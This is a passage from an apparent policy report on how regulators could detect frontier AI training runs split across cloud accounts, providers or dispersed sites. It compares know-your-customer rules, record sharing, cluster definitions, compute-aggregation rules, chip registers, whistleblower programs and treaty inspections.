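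Rahman and Tajdari point out that the method of Seferis and Fist fails if customers can hide training from each host, and their classifier greatly reduces that danger. But it does not link accounts used for the same run. In the six-account example, the developer could openly declare six training jobs, and a perfect classifier would confirm all six declarations. It would also correctly label the machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning as inference, even though their operations count toward the run's total.

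### Linking the accounts to one customer

Cloud companies are in a good position to run know-your-customer checks, which are meant to establish who is behind an account. Egan and Heim, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, observe that a chip seller controls only the first sale, while a cloud provider can keep verifying its users and cut off any who fail.

Billing records are a poor substitute, because providers collect them to get paid. A card and an address are enough for that, even if the customer is a company with no staff, registered last month. One owner could control six such companies with different names, directors and banks. To connect them, a provider has to ask who ultimately owns each one and check the answer against company registers, some of which do not publish owners. Shared login devices or internet addresses can reveal common control that the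 paperwork hides, but only if someone compares records across providers.

A reseller rents chips in bulk and rents them out again in smaller amounts, so the provider's customer is the reseller rather than the chips' user. If a reseller serves 500 small laboratories on 6,000 chips, the algorithms treat all of their jobs as one customer's and flag them for inspection. If one developer rents through six resellers, the providers record six unrelated names. Preventing both errors requires resellers to identify their own customers and pass the identities, or codes for them, to the provider.

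Splitting a run also increases the number of providers that could host part of it. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host a frontier run, which would make coordination manageable. But each provider in the six-account example needs to host only a sixth of a run, and more companies can supply 5,800 H100s than 35,000. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that if training runs keep growing, they would have to involve more providers, which makes it still harder to combine the records.

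Some of those providers will be abroad. If two of the six are in countries that don't share records, the regulator can add up only

4 × 2 × 10^25 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the run appears to be under California's threshold. Seferis and Fist regard this as the main obstacle to their proposal and call it political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers could begin exchanging key information voluntarily before governments agree.

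### Comparing records without exposing customers

Providers have good reasons not to share their customer lists with one another. The lists are commercially valuable, and antitrust authorities may object when competitors exchange details of their customers' purchases. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore calls for a secure, privacy-preserving way to exchange the information. Transformer suggests that the government run a sharing program among the providers. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, identifying customers by code instead of legal name.

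Providers could produce the codes with a keyed hash. Each provider would establish the customer's ultimate owner and combine its registration number with a secret key that all the providers share, so the same owner would always get the same code. The central body would receive the code, the dates, the chip-hours and the amount of outside traffic. It would not hold the key, so it could not recover the owners by hashing every number in a company register and looking for matches.

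For the six accounts, the body would receive six reports of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the same code and add them up. It would ask the providers to reveal the customer only after doing so. The law could require the same procedure for any total above, say, half the threshold, so that a regulator would learn about a run before it crossed the threshold.

If a provider encodes a subsidiary's number instead of the parent's, the resulting code is completely different, so the system is only as reliable as the ownership checks behind it. The central body could also match accounts by their traffic. If each provider also reported coded versions of the addresses with which a job exchanged the most data, the central body could spot heavy traffic between two accounts with different owners. These reports would reveal more about customers' business than a daily total does, and compressed updates and shared storage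 would cause the same difficulty.

Record matching doesn't have to catch every split run to deter most developers. Suppose an undeclared run is worth V to the developer, a regulator finds it with probability p, and the developer then loses the model and pays a fine F. Splitting the run pays off on average only if

(1 − p) × V > p × F.

With V at €100 million and F at €15 million, the fixed amount in the EU's AI Act, the regulator would need to find more than 87% of such runs to make them unprofitable. If the fine were €400 million, finding 20% would be enough. A shell company with no assets will pay neither fine, which is another reason to identify the owner. This simple calculation also leaves out damage to a company's reputation, and it may not apply to a government that wants the AI model for military reasons.

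### US rules on cloud customers

The United States has been writing rules about cloud customers mainly to enforce its export controls on China. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, proposed a general rule on customer identification. *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes how the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to maintain customer identification programs. BIS could also have restricted access by foreign users who posed a cyber threat. The coverage of resellers is most relevant to split runs. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still weighing the arguments for leaving cloud access unregulated.

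Later requirements are narrower. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, so an exporter needs a license to supply any subsidiary of a Chinese company, even one outside China. A regulator would need the same ownership test for shell companies, but here it determines only who may receive chips and doesn't measure anyone's total compute.

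The most important change is an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from getting around the export controls by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

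"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. At 16 bits, the limit works out to

12,000,000 / 16 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

or about 760 H100s. BIS has thus arrived at nearly the same figure as the speed test derived from Seferis and Fist, where R was 9 × 10^17. The burden is much smaller because the rule covers customers from a limited group of countries instead of everyone who rents chips. Like the speed test, it measures capacity and not work done. Running for 100 days at the usual 40% of peak, 760 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a small part of any frontier run.

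Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further by changing the legal definition of an export to include remote access to computing. The November rule works through exports and transfers of the chips themselves, so the bill would give BIS more direct authority over the cloud service. The Carnegie Endowment explains that if BIS then wrote rules under that authority, providers would have to verify that both their buyers and the end users were unrestricted or had a license. Checking end users would address the reseller problem.

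The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, and The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists a Senate vote as pending. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment also sets out the case against restrictions, which is that open access lets the US government observe what Chinese technology companies are doing, protects American providers' market share and preserves leverage for later.

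A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar want to let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. That could give the department a few early leads. But a provider can report only what seems suspicious in its own records, where a sixth of a run may look like any other large order.

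These measures would help identify split runs mainly by improving the identity records. None of them requires rival providers to compare those records, and rules that depend on a customer's ties to China or other embargoed countries don't cover an American developer with six accounts.

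## Registration, aggregation rules and inspection

Cloud records cover only rented chips. If a developer buys chips and spreads them over several sites, no cloud provider can report on it. Governments have therefore also considered registering computing clusters directly. The law then has to define when chips in different places form one cluster, and when separate jobs form one training run.

### When chips count as one cluster

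Besides setting thresholds for computing speed and links, Executive Order 14110 counted machines as a cluster only if they were in a single data center and "transitively connected," a phrase quoted by Data Center Dynamics. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even without a direct link between A and C.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the limit of 10^20 operations per second, raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data center. Two campuses could therefore count as one cluster if enough fiber joined them. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of the clusters and training runs they planned for the next six months. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Violators risked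 a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to a legal note on Mondaq. President Trump revoked the order four months after the rule was proposed.

Both definitions miss dispersed nodes because they require fast links. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, conventional training between sites needed 324 gigabits per second, just above the proposed limit, while DiLoCo needed only 4.3. Suppose a developer has two sites with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a link of 10 gigabits per second. Neither site reaches 10^20 operations per second, and the link is too slow for the rule to add them together. In 100 days they could still do

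120,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The proposed rule also covered any training run above 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were, so the developer would still have had to report this run. But a cluster register is most useful for finding developers who don't report their runs, and these two sites would not be in it.

Lowering the link speed in the definition of a cluster does not solve the problem. Rahman finds that a run above 10^25 FLOP could use less than 40 megabits per second at each site, which is slower than many household connections. If the definition included links this slow, most of the internet would count as one cluster.

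*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together."

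| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed US rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) | The same | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Which chips count together | Same data center, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Links above 300 gigabits per second | Same place, links above 25 gigabits per second, or joint work |
| Duty of the owner | Report the cluster | Report the cluster each quarter | Keep it in a monitored facility |

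The treaty's last test covers dispersed runs in principle, because replicas that merge their updates are working together however slow the link between them is. But an official who visited one of the sites would see only 16 chips and an ordinary internet connection, which the treaty allows. The official would already need evidence that the site was part of a larger run to apply the test.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because it fits their limits on training runs. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

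The two-year figure holds only if each small cluster works alone. Rahman calculates that two such nodes, with hardware costing about $1.6 million, could together pass 10^24 FLOP within two years.

### A second trigger based on memory

All the cluster limits Rahman reviewed were based only on computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node can stay below 16 H100-equivalents while having more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman recommends that the treaty also cover any cluster whose accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) exceeds 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s.

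Memory matters because a node that trains a whole replica has to store more than the model's weights. It also needs room for the gradient and for the running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight. Rahman's figures work out to about 14 bytes per weight, so the largest model that fits in 1,280 GB has about

1,280 × 10^9 / 14 ≈ 91 × 10^9 weights.

Without the memory limit, an unregistered node could train a model of about 240 billion weights. A developer held to 91 billion by the limit would have to overtrain the smaller model or split each copy of a larger one across several nodes, and both waste compute. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many nodes for a model of equal quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. That would raise the cost from $31 million to roughly $46 million, which a well-funded developer could still pay.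 The extra sites may be a stronger deterrent than the added cost, because each needs staff, equipment and premises that someone could notice.

The memory limit would matter mainly for runs of intermediate size. In Rahman's cheapest scenario for 10^24 FLOP, the two nodes have exactly 1,280 GB each, so the limit would not affect them. The nodes in the 10^26 scenario are also the size of 16 H100s, because the developer already splits each copy of the model between nodes. The memory limit would be easy to add, but it would do little to protect the treaty's own limit of 10^24 FLOP.

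### Which operations to add together

A cluster definition determines which hardware an owner must register. Deciding whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold also requires an aggregation rule, which specifies the operations to add together. The total can cover a single run, a model's whole life or everything a developer trains.

Under the proposed US rule, compute would have been counted separately for each training run. The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so splitting a run into parallel parts would not have reduced the total. Splitting it into consecutive stages might have, because a developer could stop, save the weights and describe the next stage as a new run. The draft treaty has a similar weakness. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, applies as worded to each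 run rather than to the sum of the runs. Inspectors would still see a series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, because each one needs their approval.

Counting compute over a model's whole life closes this gap. The EU and California already include fine-tuning in their totals, and California's SB 53 also names reinforcement learning and other material modifications. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. This rule would count every replica's work, because every replica contributes to the merged weights. The law should state that generating answers for reinforcement learning also counts, since it can take most of the chips in a run.

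Lifetime counting depends on deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make this difficult. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This works poorly for the largest models because a third of their compute is so large. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could use almost 10^26 FLOP to modify it, nearly ten times the EU's threshold, without becoming a provider. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). A fixed amount does not grow with the original model,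 but it needs updating as methods improve.

The broadest rule would add up all the compute that a developer and its affiliates use for training in a given period. The regulator would not need to prove that any of the chips worked together, so neither parallel nor sequential structuring would help the developer. A future law could use SB 53's definition of affiliates, which covers companies that control one another or are under common control. SB 53 uses this definition to add up revenue, because its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year.

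A developer-wide total would also include many unrelated models. A company that trained 12 models with 10^25 FLOP each would pass 10^26 FLOP without training any model near that size. The total is therefore better suited to deciding which companies to question than to deciding which duties apply. A regulator could require any group of affiliated companies whose combined training passed 10^26 FLOP to list its models and give a lifetime total for each. The legal duties would still depend on the totals for individual models.

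Officials could check those totals in two ways. Erben and colleagues describe one method that starts from the hardware and another that starts from the model's size and training data. The second does not depend on where the chips were, which makes it useful for a split run. If a model has 500 billion weights and learned from 40 trillion tokens, then by the rule of six operations per weight per token its training took

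6 × 500 × 10^9 × 40 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is the total for the developer with six cloud accounts. An official who received records from only one account would find 2 × 10^25 FLOP and could tell from the total that most of the hardware was missing from the records. The official can easily confirm the number of weights from the finished model but gets the number of tokens from the developer, and a developer willing to lie about its sites could lie about that too.

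### What banking law adds

Besides banning structuring, American law requires banks to add up cash transactions made in one business day if they know the transactions are by or for the same person. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Under a similar ban in the draft treaty, countries may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips to keep a cluster below the limit. The treaty also bars rotating exempt chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

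Proving intent to evade would be harder than in banking, because AI developers often have legitimate reasons to use several sites, while someone who deposits $9,000 every few days usually has few innocent explanations. A requirement to declare every site that contributes to a model would remove the need to prove intent, since a developer who left one out would have broken the law whatever the reason. Courts could still impose a higher penalty for deliberate evasion.

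The aggregation period also has to be much longer than the one-day window that suits cash, because a sequential run could last for years, with long pauses between its stages. A lifetime total has no time limit, but a developer-wide total should cover at least several years.

### Chip registers and location checks

Registering individual chips would help regulators find owners who stay below every cluster limit. The draft treaty requires each country to register its covered clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. Each entry includes the cluster's location, its chips' serial numbers and the connections between them. Moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip stays registered until officials certify its destruction. Monitoring of new chips would start in the factory, which is practical because a few companies make nearly all of them.

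Dispersed training needs more chips than a central cluster to get the same result, which makes a register more effective because a developer has to obtain more hardware without leaving a record. But a dispersed run can also mix different kinds of chips. Rahman warns that a developer could add older, unregistered chips to registered ones and raise a run above the threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find the chips already in use through sales records, power consumption and interviews with data center technicians. Their proposed treaty would not register every loose chip below the cluster limit, so it would leave a gap for the smallest dispersed runs.

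Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away. Timings from several servers can narrow down the area. If many chips stopped responding, the regulator would know something was wrong, even without knowing where they had gone.

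Inspectors can use a chip's location to know where to go, and many small sites under common ownership would be a reason to ask questions. Location doesn't show what a chip is doing or which other chips it works with. The main obstacle is that many existing chips lack the firmware these checks need. Scher and colleagues' best estimate is that secure remote monitoring will take two to five more years to develop, plus time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones.

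### Staff, purchases and short-notice inspections

A dispersed operation has more people who could report it. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

With 300 people, the chance is 95%. The 1% is only an illustration, and a technician who installs a server may not know what it will run. But the calculation shows why Rahman expects whistleblower programs to work best against large networks. They would work much less well against a run on two nodes, which a few people could operate.

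Rewards could make people more likely to report violations. Rahman's proposal is modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a similar program at BIS, with anonymous reporting, for violations of the export controls on AI chips. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs, because they may use chips that the developer bought legally.

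If an informant's reward is a percentage of the penalty, its size depends on how large the penalty is. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000 at most. That may not persuade an engineer to risk a well-paid career. The EU's fixed maximum of €15 million would produce rewards of €1.5 million to €4.5 million at the same percentages.

Purchases also leave evidence. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a dispersed run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 would cost about $441 million under the treaty's limits, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. A private company could hardly spend that much without it showing up in bank records, invoices and customs data. A $1.6 million purchase of AI chips is harder to spot because it looks like thousands of others.

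Inspections can confirm a lead. Under the draft treaty, a country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The treaty allows at most 20 of these inspections per country each year. Rahman gives a similar figure, 18 a year, for U.S. and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022.

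With so few visits, inspectors need good leads. Suppose a country has 1,000 small sites that could be hiding part of a run, and 34 of them are, the number in Rahman's scenario for 10^25 FLOP. Twenty random inspections would find at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 50%.

The probability is 4% for a run on two nodes. The inspectors would also have to recognize that a site was part of a larger run, since a site with 16 chips is legal by itself. Saved models and records of exchanges with other machines could provide the evidence. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods keep working when nodes drop out.

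### Private developers and states

Rahman rates the main measures by how well they would work against private developers and against states. The ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
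| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the other two. Limiting internet connections would affect millions of households, unlike the data center caps discussed earlier. Traffic monitoring scores badly because a dispersed run can use very little bandwidth.

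The high ratings against private developers seem reasonable for runs with dozens or hundreds of sites. They look too optimistic for runs at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which need only two nodes and involve few employees or purchases to notice. At that scale, detection would depend mostly on the chip register.

A state can classify a project, hide its purchases in a military budget and imprison people who report it. The draft treaty therefore promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though they would still have to leave the country.

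A state may be able to hide its chips in a single data center instead of dispersing them. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a data center with 1,000 H100s. At the rate used throughout this report, such a site would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days and 10^25 in about 290. It would also be simpler to run than a network of small sites, and fewer people would have to know about it.

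The treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, must approve each short-notice inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. These two countries have the most chips, and they would be the hardest to inspect against their will, although a refusal would look suspicious and both would keep gathering intelligence independently.

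### The burden and the power of monitoring

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft treaty's limits are meant to exempt most household and personal use. The *Summary* puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, sixteen H100s would equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

Universities and small companies are closer to the limit. Rahman expects research workstations and standard eight-chip servers to remain exempt. That is true of servers with H100s, but eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceed both limits, because they count as about 18 H100-equivalents (about 2.3 each) and have 1,536 GB of memory. A laboratory with eight GB200s might have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too burdensome, because many researchers already rent chips that way.

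Requiring approval for individual runs would be more intrusive. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s reach in about 36 days, the developer would have to give the treaty's staff access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also both have to approve the run in writing. A university group could therefore need permission from two governments for an ordinary research project, unless its field were exempt.

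The limits would also have to become stricter as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to about a third of the previous year's level, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and two after the next, and monitoring would eventually reach consumer computers. To prevent this, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, including distributed methods that could work outside monitored facilities. These restrictions could stop some work on low-communication training, which also helps companies keep large runs going when hardware fails.

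Monitoring gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. A government could use a register of every large cluster to locate its rivals' computers, and the draft treaty allows for mechanisms to disable chips remotely. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Companies in other countries would have to trust two foreign governments with commercially valuable information.

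Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. The strength of their argument depends on how close and how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. The argument is weak support for applying the same powers to a domestic reporting threshold, where a regulator mainly needs to know who trained what.

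A domestic system could work with much less. One agency could keep the register without being able to switch off chips, and a court could approve inspections of private sites. The law could also bar other agencies from using the data for unrelated purposes. These limits would slow enforcement, but a frontier run lasts about 100 days, so a regulator that learned of it early would usually have time to get a court order.
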